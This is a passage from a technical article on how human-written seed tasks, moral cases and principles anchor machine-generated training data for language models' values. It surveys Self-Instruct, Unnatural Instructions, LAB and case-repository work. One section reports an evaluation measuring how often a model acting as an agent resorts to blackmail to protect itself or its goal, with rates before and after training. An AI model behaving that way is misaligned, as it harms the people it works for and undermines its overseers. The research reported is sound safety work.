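# Human-written seed cases and principles as anchors for synthetic value data

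## What human-written anchors are and how synthetic value data are made

Synthetic value data are machine-generated texts used to train a language model's judgment and behavior on questions of value, such as whether to keep a confidence, how bluntly to give bad news, or when to refuse a request. People write only a small part of the input, which includes sample tasks, difficult situations, and perhaps a few example answers and a document of principles. A language model then turns this material into thousands or millions of training items. Any human-written text that steers a larger machine-generated dataset is called an anchor. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model trained on it is called the student.

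The generator and the student may be the same model, or an older and a newer version of it. Anthropic describes an example in its announcement of the 2026 constitution, which sets out the principles for its Claude models. Claude uses the constitution to produce documents, conversations, responses and rankings of responses, and Anthropic can use all of these to train later Claude models.

### How training shapes a model

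A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course, says this data often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. For example, given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B writes George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

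Supervised fine-tuning turns this into something that answers. The developer collects example prompts with responses and adjusts the model so that each token of the response becomes more probable. For a prompt *x* and a target response *y\**, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to each token. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote *y\**. A sentence by a moral philosopher and the same sentence by another language model change the student in exactly the same way.

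In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare two whole responses to the same prompt. The developer trains a reward model to score the preferred response higher, then uses reinforcement learning to move the student towards high-scoring responses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this shows the student which responses are better and worse, whereas fine-tuning gives it one specific response to learn. In mathematics or programming, a mechanical check of the answer can replace the reward model. Questions of value usually have no such check, so the judgment has to come from text that somebody has written.

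### Why developers generate the data

For a while, people wrote that text. Databricks employees wrote the 15,000 instruction-response pairs of the Dolly dataset without consulting online material or AI output. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) cites Dolly as an example of a good-quality dataset kept small by labour costs. Datasets have since outgrown that scale. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples in 2022, and the open model Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

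Price accounts for much of the change. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lambert also thinks strong models now answer most instructions better than most human writers can at scale, though he makes exceptions for the hardest reasoning problems.

Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. The practitioners similarly cited scarce data, high collection costs and the need for scale as motives. They had trouble controlling what the generating models wrote and checked it mostly by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". The 29 interviews, ten of them with specialists in responsible AI, took place in summer 2024, so practice may have improved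 since.

Weak checking matters more for some data than for others. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic ones have little noise but a lot of bias. Different annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel. A generator repeats the same bias across items, so adding more of its data will not average the bias out. With value data, that bias may be exactly what the student model learns.

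### The pipeline

In most methods, the developer gives human-written text to a generator, which writes prompts and then answers them. A model then revises or filters the answers, and the developer trains the student on what remains.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version, used to make a "difficult advice" dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for help. The researchers showed Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, and asked it to list relevant principles grounded in the constitution. For each principle, Claude proposed types of prompt, then scenarios, then the prompts themselves, which it rewrote to sound more like real users. It then drafted an answer to each prompt. A fresh instance of Claude read each exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution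 and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. People supplied the constitution and the instructions for each step.

When Claude drafted the answers, its system prompt (standing text that precedes a conversation) included an extra instruction encouraging responses in line with the constitution. The researchers deleted that instruction before training so that the model trained on the answers would learn to respond that way without it. This technique is called context distillation.

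Kutasov and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes by leaving stages out. They used an agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will protect itself or its goal through an unethical act such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it. With the full pipeline, it misbehaved in about 1% of trials. Without the rewriting of the prompts, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%, only slightly below the 22% of the model without this training.

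Filtering alone had a fairly small effect in a related experiment. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant itself faced a temptation much like the one in the test, and kept only those in which it resisted. Training on these lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. When the researchers also gave the generator guidance about ethics and transparency, the best version lowered it to about 3%. Filtering can only select from answers the generator already tends to write, and in this case the reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the good conduct itself.

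In synthetic document fine-tuning, the student trains on generated articles, reports and stories that resemble pretraining text, rather than on conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises the common recipe, which is to split a reference document into target values and generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them. To get variety, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred document types, divide these into several thousand subtypes, and then draft and revise documents within each. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that the technique often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs in the student.

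Human text can enter this process in four forms.

| Anchor | What people write | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Seed task | An instruction, often with an answer | When the generator writes prompts, as a pattern for new tasks |
| Seed case | A situation that raises a question of value | When the generator writes prompts, as the source of variants |
| Exemplar answer | A response, written or selected by a person, that shows how to answer | When the generator writes answers, or directly in the student's training set |
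| Principle | A statement of how the model should judge or behave | When the generator writes, revises or filters answers; sometimes also when it writes prompts or documents |

Self-Instruct is the best-known method for growing a dataset from seed tasks. LIMA trained a model directly on a small set of example answers. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles.

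### What an anchor controls

An anchor can control which questions appear in the data, the form of the answers, and the judgment that the answers express. It can control one of these without controlling the others. In an invented example, a user writes that a friend has hidden three years of cash income from the tax office, and asks whether to report him.

Suppose that a developer supplies only this seed case. The generator writes variants in which the friend becomes a brother, a landlord, or an employer who withholds his workers' pension contributions. As intended, the data now contain many questions in which loyalty conflicts with the law. But the generator has also chosen the sums of money, the motives, and whether the friend has a sick child, and such details bias a case toward one answer before anyone answers it. The generator then writes the answers without guidance from the seed, so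 they reflect its default judgment, meaning what it would say on a question of value without any anchor. One model might set out the options and decline to choose, while another might urge the user to talk to the friend first.

Default judgments differ between models. Researchers at Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries that force a trade-off between values, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on them, and found that each model had its own pattern of priorities. Two developers who use the same seed case but different generators could therefore produce datasets that cover the same topic but contain conflicting advice.

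A seed task would specify even less. "Give advice on a legal problem that involves someone close to the user" specifies only a kind of request, so the generated data may never mention the tax office. If the task includes a sample answer, that answer also works as an exemplar.

Suppose the developer then adds an exemplar answer to the tax case: two short paragraphs, without headings, advising the user to speak to the friend before going to the authorities. The generator can easily copy the form, so new answers will probably be short and plain too. The judgment is harder to copy because several rules could explain it: friends come first, modest sums do not matter, or people deserve a chance to put things right themselves. These rules lead to different advice about the employer with the pension money, and the exemplar does not determine which one the generator will follow there.

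A principle applies to more situations than a single seed case does. "Respect the user's loyalties, but do not help to conceal serious harm to others" covers the friend, the brother and the employer. But it has no effect on length or layout, and it does not define "serious". It leaves open whether unpaid tax harms others and, if so, how much must be owed for the harm to be serious. The developer may have had an answer in mind, but unless it is written down, the generator will use its own. Such ambiguity is common in real documents. The Anthropic study also found thousands of direct contradictions or interpretive ambiguities in the specifications that developers publish for their models.

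The revision stage can catch a misreading if a person or a model with a different view does the revising, but often the same model does every step. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 5 as generator, rewriter and scorer. If such a model interprets "serious" more narrowly than the developer intended, the draft, the revision and the score will most likely all reflect that narrow interpretation.

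### Dose, human share and volume

Claims that a little human text has a large effect can refer to three different quantities. Dose is the number of human-written items used. Human share is the fraction of training items that humans wrote. Volume is the total amount of synthetic data, usually measured in items or tokens.

If a developer generates 10,000 conversations from 100 human-written seed cases, the dose is 100. The human share is about 1% if the seed cases are also included in the training set. It is zero if they were used only to prompt the generator, even though they shaped every conversation. Generating another 10,000 conversations from the same seeds doubles the volume and roughly halves any human share, but the dose remains 100.

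It is hard to say how many anchors a long document contains. The version of Claude's constitution used in *Constitutional adapters* has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, and one could reasonably count it as one document, 39 sections or some hundreds of principles. Kutasov and colleagues built a corpus of more than 300 million tokens around the constitution, roughly nine thousand times the length of that version.

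Human text can also make up part of a single item. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a study of bias in synthetic biographies, used two set-ups. In one, each prompt contained three human-written biographies as examples, and the generator wrote a new one. In the other, the generator continued the first 5 to 50 tokens of a human-written biography. Those tokens stayed in the finished text, so the student trained on human-written words only in this set-up.

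The amount of data alone is a poor guide to its effect. The 3 million tokens of difficult-advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test.

### Whose values the student learns

There is evidence that changing only the anchor can change a student model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification and then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the specification. There is much weaker evidence that the generator matters when the instructions stay the same. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a test in which three generators received the same template and a small Llama model was trained on 1,000 rows from each. The paper credits Gemini with the stronger representation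 of compassion-related values. It attributes this to Gemini's training for broad instruction-following, but that explanation is a guess based on a comparison of three models.

The student model's behavior also depends on its pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training gives too little coverage, a model falls back on how AI systems behave in its pretraining data, including in science fiction.

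In many cases, the student's answer wouldn't show whether it learned from the authors or the generator. If the authors would advise the user to speak to the friend first and the generator would produce the same advice, the student could have learned it from either. Only cases where the two disagree can help answer the main question, which is when the student learns the authors' values and when it learns the generator's.

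## Growing a task set from human-written seed tasks

Seed tasks give the generator little guidance on questions of value. They matter here because researchers used them to work out how to grow a large dataset from a small human-written one, and measured what the seeds and the generator each contributed.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2023), first released in 2022, sets out the method that much later work builds on. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI, both generated the training data and was trained on it.

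### The Self-Instruct loop

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets. Each had an instruction and one instance, meaning an input (if the task needed one) and a correct output. For example, one instruction was to list the countries named in a paragraph, and its instance paired a passage about the James Bond novel *Dr. No* with the list of countries in it.

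To get new instructions, the program put eight existing ones in a numbered list and had GPT-3 continue from number nine. Six came from the seed tasks. For variety, the other two came from instructions GPT-3 had written in earlier rounds.

GPT-3 then sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small, fixed set of possible answers (such as labelling a review positive or negative), and other tasks. The prompt for this step included 31 seed instructions that people had already sorted, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not.

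For most tasks, GPT-3 next wrote an input and then the output. This order worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label. For classification tasks, the researchers therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. In both cases the prompt contained a fixed set of complete human-written examples from other tasks.

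In the last step, the program filtered out instructions that were too long or too short, and those that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. It also removed instances whose output merely repeated the input, and instances that gave different outputs for the same input. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. The loop then started again with the larger pool.

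### What the similarity filter measures

ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. In its usual balanced form, the score for texts *a* and *b* is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths in words. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

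Suppose the pool already contains the question "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" and the generator proposes "Is it wrong to lie to a murderer?" Each has eight words, and seven match in order, so the score is 14/16, or 0.875. The filter rejects the new question, although many people would answer the two differently. If the generator instead proposes "May I deceive someone who trusts me?", the score is 0 and the filter accepts it, although it asks almost the same thing as the first question. This reliance on matching words is a serious weakness for value data, because changing one word in a case is often the best way to find where a principle stops applying.

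Recent evidence also suggests that varied wording is a poor sign of a useful dataset. *Less is Enough* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to measure how many task-relevant features a synthetic dataset covered. The trained model's performance rose almost linearly with coverage (r = 0.95). Standard measures of diversity in words, syntax and embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) correlated only weakly with improvement. A filter that used such features might keep both the friend and the murderer, but only if someone had first identified the features that matter for moral questions.

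### Few seeds, repeated often

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost around $600. The 175 seeds made up about 0.3% of the final pool but supplied six of the eight examples in every prompt for new instructions.

This gave each seed far more influence than each generated instruction. If the program drew evenly within each group, each seed appeared in about one prompt in 29. By the end, each generated instruction appeared in about one in 26,000, making a seed roughly 900 times as likely to be used. The generation settings seem to have stopped each list before its sixteenth item, which would allow at most seven new instructions per prompt. If so, the program needed at least 7,500 prompts, and the average seed appeared in more than 250 of them. Counting rejected instructions would raise both numbers.

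Seeds had even more influence when GPT-3 wrote the instances, because every example in those prompts was human-written. One of the fixed examples for classification tasks labelled a call for universal access to healthcare as Democratic and a call for lower taxes as Republican. GPT-3 wrote instances for 11,584 classification tasks, so it presumably processed this example more than 11,000 times. The example may not have affected the data, but something an author chose in passing can clearly become a fixed part of the prompt.

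Wang and colleagues explain that seeds encourage variety and demonstrate correct ways to do a task. A coding seed makes further coding tasks more likely, and its sample output shows the generator that it should answer in code. They expected more diverse seeds to produce more diverse and better data, but kept the same 175 seeds throughout. The generated tasks did not keep the seeds' mix of task types. They counted 14% of the seeds as classification tasks, whereas GPT-3 put 22% of the generated instructions in that category.

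### What the student gained

The researchers first tested the student on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions, using 100 instances of each task. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's answers with reference answers. The original GPT-3 scored 6.8, and the version trained on its own generated data scored 39.9. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained with human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

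Much of this gain probably came from changes in the form of the answers. The original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, so a model that only learned to give a short answer and then stop would score far higher. Human-written data from the benchmark's own training tasks still worked better, raising GPT-3's score to 49.5. Adding the generated data raised it to 51.6.

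To test the model on tasks closer to ordinary use, some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of these researchers rated the answers on a four-level scale without knowing which model had written each one. The Self-Instruct model's share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001's. The raters agreed substantially on whether an answer was acceptable (Cohen's kappa 0.75), though both were on the team that developed Self-Instruct.

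### What the seeds left to the generator

One of the researchers also checked 200 generated instructions, each with one instance. They found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs were appropriate. The seeds showed GPT-3 how to write sensible tasks but couldn't give it the knowledge to answer them, so only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. All three parts were valid in 54% of the items.

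The audit did not assess whose values the outputs expressed. In one generated item that the researchers list as valid, the instruction is to email a friend for advice about a situation. GPT-3 wrote both the situation and the email. A programmer is close to a deadline, and the manager wants them to work late every day that week. In the email, the programmer doubts that this is possible because of other commitments. An email from an employee willing to stay late would have followed the instruction just as well. The email had to express some attitude to overtime, and the programmer's reluctance went into the training data.

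To find out how much poor answers limited the student, Wang and colleagues kept the generated instructions and inputs but had the best general-purpose model then available rewrite the outputs. The student trained on the new outputs did 10% better in the human evaluation. More data from GPT-3 helped much less. When the researchers trained on subsets of different sizes, performance almost stopped rising after 16,000 instructions. On Super-NaturalInstructions it levelled off even earlier, at a few hundred.

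Since the seeds stayed the same at every size, the curve measures the effect of the amount of generated data but not the number of seeds. It suggests that the student model soon learned most of what it could from GPT-3's answers, and that further improvement needed a better source of answers. Stanford's Alpaca project used a stronger source throughout. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) reports that the project generated 52,000 instructions from 175 seed tasks with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

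Wang and colleagues warned of two problems that matter especially for value data. Language models do best on material common in their pretraining text, so the team expected most of the benefit to go to common tasks and thought the method might be brittle on unusual or creative ones. They also feared that repeatedly training a model on its own output would amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about gender and race. They had already seen a mild form of this in the unbalanced labels, which reflected the model's prior biases. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites later research that supports both concerns: synthetic text can amplify biases, and models trained on it can gradually lose the ability to represent rare events. ROUGE-L filtering does little against either problem because it can remove repeated instructions but does not detect missing topics.

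### Fifteen examples

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2023) used far fewer seeds. They took 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, divided them into five sets of three, and asked text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, to write a fourth example after each set. They repeated this with some randomness in the sampling and collected 68,478 examples. They estimate that a person could write the 15 seeds in about an hour.

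Each seed contained an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, such as "True or False", but no output. The generator wrote all the outputs in a separate step, working from the new instruction, its input and any constraints, so the seeds could influence only the questions and the permitted form of the answers. In a check of 200 examples, 56.5% were correct, about the same as in Self-Instruct, and 21.5% failed because of a wrong output.

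The students, versions of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, still did well. The researchers trained one on 64,000 generated examples and another on 64,000 human-curated examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on human-curated data scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, 54.0 against 51.9. The model trained on generated data scored much higher on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, 42.0 against 34.6.

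Honovich and colleagues also generated 2,000 examples from each of the five seed sets and trained a separate student on each batch. Four of the students scored between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth scored 41.9. Only one of the three seeds in the weakest set constrained the answer, while every other set had at least two that did. The generator reproduced this pattern, and 1,376 of the 2,000 examples from the weakest set had no constraint, compared with between 28 and 880 for the other sets. This accidental feature of three seeds lowered the student's score by about 5 points.

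The choice of generator could matter much more. In another set of runs, Honovich and colleagues replaced text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 in one or both stages.

| Model that wrote the instructions and inputs | Model that wrote the outputs | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

GPT-3 could write usable questions, but the student model learned almost nothing when trained on its answers. GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then repeated itself or digressed. In Self-Instruct, the same model had written outputs that worked reasonably well, probably because its prompts included complete human-written answers that showed it when to stop. If so, the sample outputs strongly affected the form of a base model's answers. A generator that already follows instructions relies less on such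 samples, so its default style determines the form.

Those habits and the format of the seeds can also limit the student. Honovich and colleagues found that students relied too much on the rigid layout carried over from the seeds into the generated examples. The researchers had a model rephrase the instructions in freer language, which expanded the dataset to about 240,000 examples. The LMentry score rose from 42.0 to 50.7, while the score on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has the same layout as the seeds, fell to 49.3.

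Performance in this study kept rising up to 64,000 examples, while in Self-Instruct it plateaued. The two results are closer than they look because the rise was log-linear. Each doubling of the data added about the same number of points, so going from 32,000 to 64,000 examples helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The studies also used different student models, generators and tests.

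### Sorting the seeds into a taxonomy

A flat list of seeds does not specify which of their topics the generator should develop. In *LAB*, which describes a method from IBM, Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) argue that random sampling makes this worse. Eight seeds on unrelated topics give the generator no particular subject, only a rough average of the pool, so it defaults to the kinds of tasks it already tends to write. It produces few unusual tasks, even when someone has written seeds for them.

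In LAB, people organise the tasks in a tree. The main branches are knowledge, foundational skills such as mathematics and coding, and compositional skills, which combine the other two, as in writing a company-wide email about quarterly results. Each branch divides into narrower subjects, and each final subject, or leaf, has one to three human-written examples. The program shows the generator examples from only one leaf at a time, so that the data covers every subject. If the student model does poorly at a task, a developer can add a leaf for it.

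The generator, Mixtral-8x7B, writes questions for the leaf, rejects unsuitable ones, answers the rest and scores the answers from 1 to 3. For subjects where the model's knowledge is limited, it also receives documents and must base its answers on them. The human-written rules for each stage also encode preferences. For example, the scoring instructions give a correct but brief answer 2 points and reserve 3 for a detailed explanation, so a developer who wanted short, plain advice would have to change these instructions as well as the examples.

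Sudalairaj and colleagues generated about 1.2 million items and trained two students on them. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the student based on Llama 2 got 7.23, while the best comparable model got 7.20. The student based on Mistral got 7.66, against 7.34. Both of those comparable models had learned from GPT-4, a stronger model than Mixtral. But LAB also used its own training schedule, and the comparison included no student trained on the same seeds sampled at random, so it doesn't directly test the argument about averaged prompts, though that argument is plausible.

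A taxonomy gives the people who write it control over coverage that a flat list does not. For value data, they could add a leaf for confidences between siblings, and the generator would have to write about it. They lose some of this control when a model draws up the taxonomy. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that needs only a human description or some sample data, from which a model proposes how items should vary and expands each proposal into a tree. Each expansion may miss a branch, which leaves everything beneath that branch out of the dataset. The system has steps to reduce such losses, but the result still depends on what the model includes in a subject. *TaP* (2025) uses a taxonomy to generate preference data without seed samples.

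### How many seeds, and which ones

Later experiments also suggest that the number of seeds matters less than their quality and spread. *DataEvolver* (2026), a system for preparing training data, normally uses 20 seed examples to show the format and quality it should produce. It remained highly effective with only 5 in a test that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 items. A few examples can show what a good training item looks like, but covering the range of situations in which a value applies would probably take more.

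Choosing seeds at random makes the outcome less predictable than drawing them from separate clusters of similar items. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) compared the two methods, using between 5% and 20% of a dataset as seeds. Performance rose steadily as clustered seeds were added, but with random seeds it was erratic and sometimes fell as the number grew. A developer who tried only one random selection could easily misjudge how many seeds are enough.

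*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) found something similar for preference data, which is closer to questions of value. Selecting each new seed to be as far as possible from those already chosen reduced the variation in performance between runs by about 40% compared with random selection. But the average benefit was small. A Llama model did slightly better with the spread-out seeds, and a Mistral model was not sensitive to the choice.

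The difficulty of the seeds can also matter. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, using data generated from questions selected for being hard. With randomly selected, easier seeds, training became unstable after about 300 steps and the model improved less. Hard questions in that setting have checkable answers, but people may disagree about a hard moral case. If the seed for such a case has no answer, the generator has to decide the answer, which is the most difficult part.

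Most of these experiments measure the student's performance and so reveal only indirectly how far the seeds moved the generator. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses a more direct measure. The generator first writes data with no examples in its prompt, then with *k* examples, and the researchers compare the average of some property φ in the two sets:

$$\text{shift} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_k}[\phi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_0}[\phi(z)]\,\right|$$

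The paper applies this to tabular data, but the calculation would work equally well for advice. If φ is 1 when an answer recommends reporting a friend to the tax office and 0 otherwise, the data generated without examples show the generator's default judgment, and the shift shows how far the seeds changed it. A shift near zero would mean that the seeds either had no effect on the default or already matched it.

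### Seeds in current pipelines

Developers still show a generator a few examples and ask for more, but they often no longer write those seeds for the purpose. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) starts from more than 88,000 existing questions in mathematics, science and coding, without answers, and has the model write and check the solutions. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) reports that small seed sets and weak generators often produce duplicates. Its own seeds are 25,443 existing programming questions and 1.43 million instructions that a model had already generated. *FineInstructions* (2026) replaces the short seed list with about 18 million instruction templates, which a model fills in from pretraining documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the roughly 1.08 billion instructions produced.

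So many seeds are available that selecting them has become a separate task. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) argues that the diversity and quality of the data depend largely on the choice of seeds, and filters existing instructions for the most informative ones. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) takes the student model into account when selecting questions, then has GPT-4o write similar ones from prompts with five examples. Other methods change how the generator uses a seed. CodecLM, as described in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), reduces each seed to a description of its task type, subject and difficulty, and generates new tasks from that description. A seed about a friend's unpaid tax would become something like "personal advice, law, moderate difficulty", which could lose the conflict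 of loyalties.

Some projects still ask people to write seeds, especially where generation works poorly. For *SearchInstruct* (2025), a method for adapting models to specialist fields, experts wrote questions from a guideline that emphasised abstract reasoning and subjective judgment, because such questions are difficult to generate from documents. In a cheaper version, annotators still helped write the questions, but they first asked a model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to suggest subtopics, which influenced the subjects they considered.

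## Using human-written moral cases as seeds

A seed case, unlike a seed task, gives the generator facts to work from, such as what someone did, who it affects and what the user is thinking of doing about it. Some seed cases include a verdict, which is a person's judgment of what the user should do or how the assistant should answer.

The facts of a moral case need more care than the details of an ordinary task. If a seed task asks for a summary of a newspaper article, the generator can swap in almost any other article and the task still works. In a moral case, changing or adding one fact for variety can make a sound verdict wrong. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave three versions of a situation to a model they had trained to list the values that bear on an act. For "Leticia kisses Marco", the model rated consent as a value that could count either way. When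 they added that Marco doesn't agree, the model counted consent against the kiss. When they made him sick instead, the model treated health as relevant and counted it against the kiss.

### Varying one feature at a time

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described a procedure for deliberately expanding cases and tried its first steps on requests for legal advice. They collected 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a company that makes free mobile games asks what its legal strategy should be, given that it has millions of American users, sells their data and shows them ads.

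Next, 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers in the US and UK, met online in six small workshops in August 2023 to name the features that matter. The researchers showed them the cases with five types of AI response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. The experts chose the types they would be happy for a member of the public to receive and explained which facts decided their choice. For the games company, they named its location, the kind of data it collects, the wording of its terms of service, whether children play, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

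GPT-4 then varied a single feature of the case. Its prompt contained the case, the feature and the number of variants to write, *n*. A larger *n* divided the feature more finely. With *n* = 3, GPT-4 wrote one case in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data independently, and one in which they also share it with the company.

These variants show how hard it is to change only one thing. In the original case, the owner asked an open question about legal strategy. GPT-4 narrowed the question to privacy law, advertising rules and user consent in all three variants, although the prompt was meant to vary only what the advertisers do. Someone checking the variants for the intended change could easily miss that the question had changed too.

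In the last step, members of the public rate a case's five responses from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they are, how likely they are to harm the rater, and how likely they are to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit a variant or regenerate it with a different feature or *n*. Feng and colleagues expect some variants to make poor precedents, either because nobody cares much about the outcome or because a key detail is missing. Their work shows how to build such a collection, but they report no ratings and trained no model on the cases, so we can't tell from it whether the collection improves a model's behaviour.

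Judging the variants would take a lot of work. If each of the 33 cases had five features, with three variants for each, GPT-4 would write 495 variants, and one person rating every response on every scale would have to give 7,425 ratings. Combining five features with three settings each would produce far more, with 243 versions of each case, or about 8,000 in all. A developer will therefore probably vary one feature at a time and miss problems that arise only when features combine, such as advertisers sharing data from a game that children play.

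### How far one verdict reaches

The less expensive alternative is to have the generator judge the variants, using the human verdict on the original case as a guide. How well this works depends on the variant. Suppose the person who wrote the tax case, in which the friend hid three years' income, decides that the user should speak to the friend first. The table shows three possible reasons for this verdict and the advice that follows from each in four generated variants.

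| Generated variant | Loyalty | Modest sum | A chance to put things right | Does the verdict settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is the user's brother | Speak to him first | Speak to him first | Speak to him first | Yes |
| He hid one year's income | Speak to him first | Speak to him first | Speak to him first | Yes |
| He hid $900,000 | Speak to him first | Report him | Speak to him first | No |
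| The user has raised it twice and he refuses to pay | Keep quiet | Let it go | Report him | No |

The verdict carries over to the variants with the brother and the single year because neither change weakens any of the possible reasons for it. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. If the user should be patient with a friend over three years' income, the case for patience over one year's is at least as good. The other two variants each remove one possible reason, so the generator has to decide whether that reason was the one that counted. Its default judgment then enters the data attached to a human-written case and verdict, and nothing in the finished item shows that this happened.

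A developer could look for such variants in advance by asking the generator for several explanations of the verdict and checking whether they lead to the same advice. People would then need to judge only the variants where the explanations disagree. The check would fail, though, if the generator never proposed the author's real reason.

### Cases or general rules

The best argument for cases is that they show how considerations weigh against each other. Most people would accept both "be loyal to your friends" and "obey the law", but these rules don't settle what to do when they conflict. A verdict on the tax case does, at least for those facts. Feng and colleagues compare this to the common law, in which judges' earlier decisions guide later ones and principles emerge gradually. They also cite casuistry, an older tradition of moral reasoning that starts from particular circumstances. They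 want cases to complement written constitutions, and suggest that developers keep adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

Cases may also make agreement easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the hope that people who disagree about a broader principle or its meaning can still agree on what to do in a particular case, an idea it traces mainly to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy. (The paper's author has since started working with the researchers who proposed the method.) For example, two people might both tell the user to speak to the friend first, one out of loyalty and the other because the sum is small. A developer that wants public support for its model's behaviour can use their shared verdict without resolving their disagreement about the reasons.

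But the disagreement returns when the generator writes variants. If the friend had hidden $900,000, one of these two people would still speak to him first and the other would report him. Since a bare case doesn't include which of its features decided it, the developer may learn very little from agreement on the case about the answers in the dataset. This is a serious objection to using cases as seeds, because nearly all of the training items will be variants.

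Feng and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that experts can label the features. If the expert who wrote the tax case adds that the friend had not yet had a chance to correct his tax return, the generator can use that label to advise speaking to him first, even if he hid $900,000. The label is less useful once he has refused twice, because it implies that the reason for waiting has gone but not whether the user should report him or drop the matter.

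The labels from the legal workshops contain less than this. GPT-4 can use the label "involvement of minors" to decide what to vary, but not to determine whether the presence of children should make the assistant more cautious, or by how much. That would have to come from the public ratings. If the experts also wrote down the direction and weight, they would be writing a rule, though a narrow one with an example attached. Most authors would probably use their time better by adding a verdict and a sentence or two of reasons to a case than by writing a second bare case.

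### Letting the generator name what matters

In ValuePrism, a dataset by Sorensen and colleagues, people wrote the situations and GPT-4 wrote the considerations that bear on them. The researchers started with 1.3 million queries that users had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a model that gives moral judgments. They filtered out irrelevant and badly formed queries and reduced toxic or sexual ones to about 5%, which left 31,000 situations. Most are a single phrase, such as "Giving your friend a dog for his birthday".

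GPT-4 produced 218,000 values, rights and duties, about seven for each situation. It explained each one and labelled whether it supported the act, opposed it, or could do either. For example, it listed honesty and a duty to obey the law in favour of declaring one's full income to the tax agency, and a right to privacy against it.

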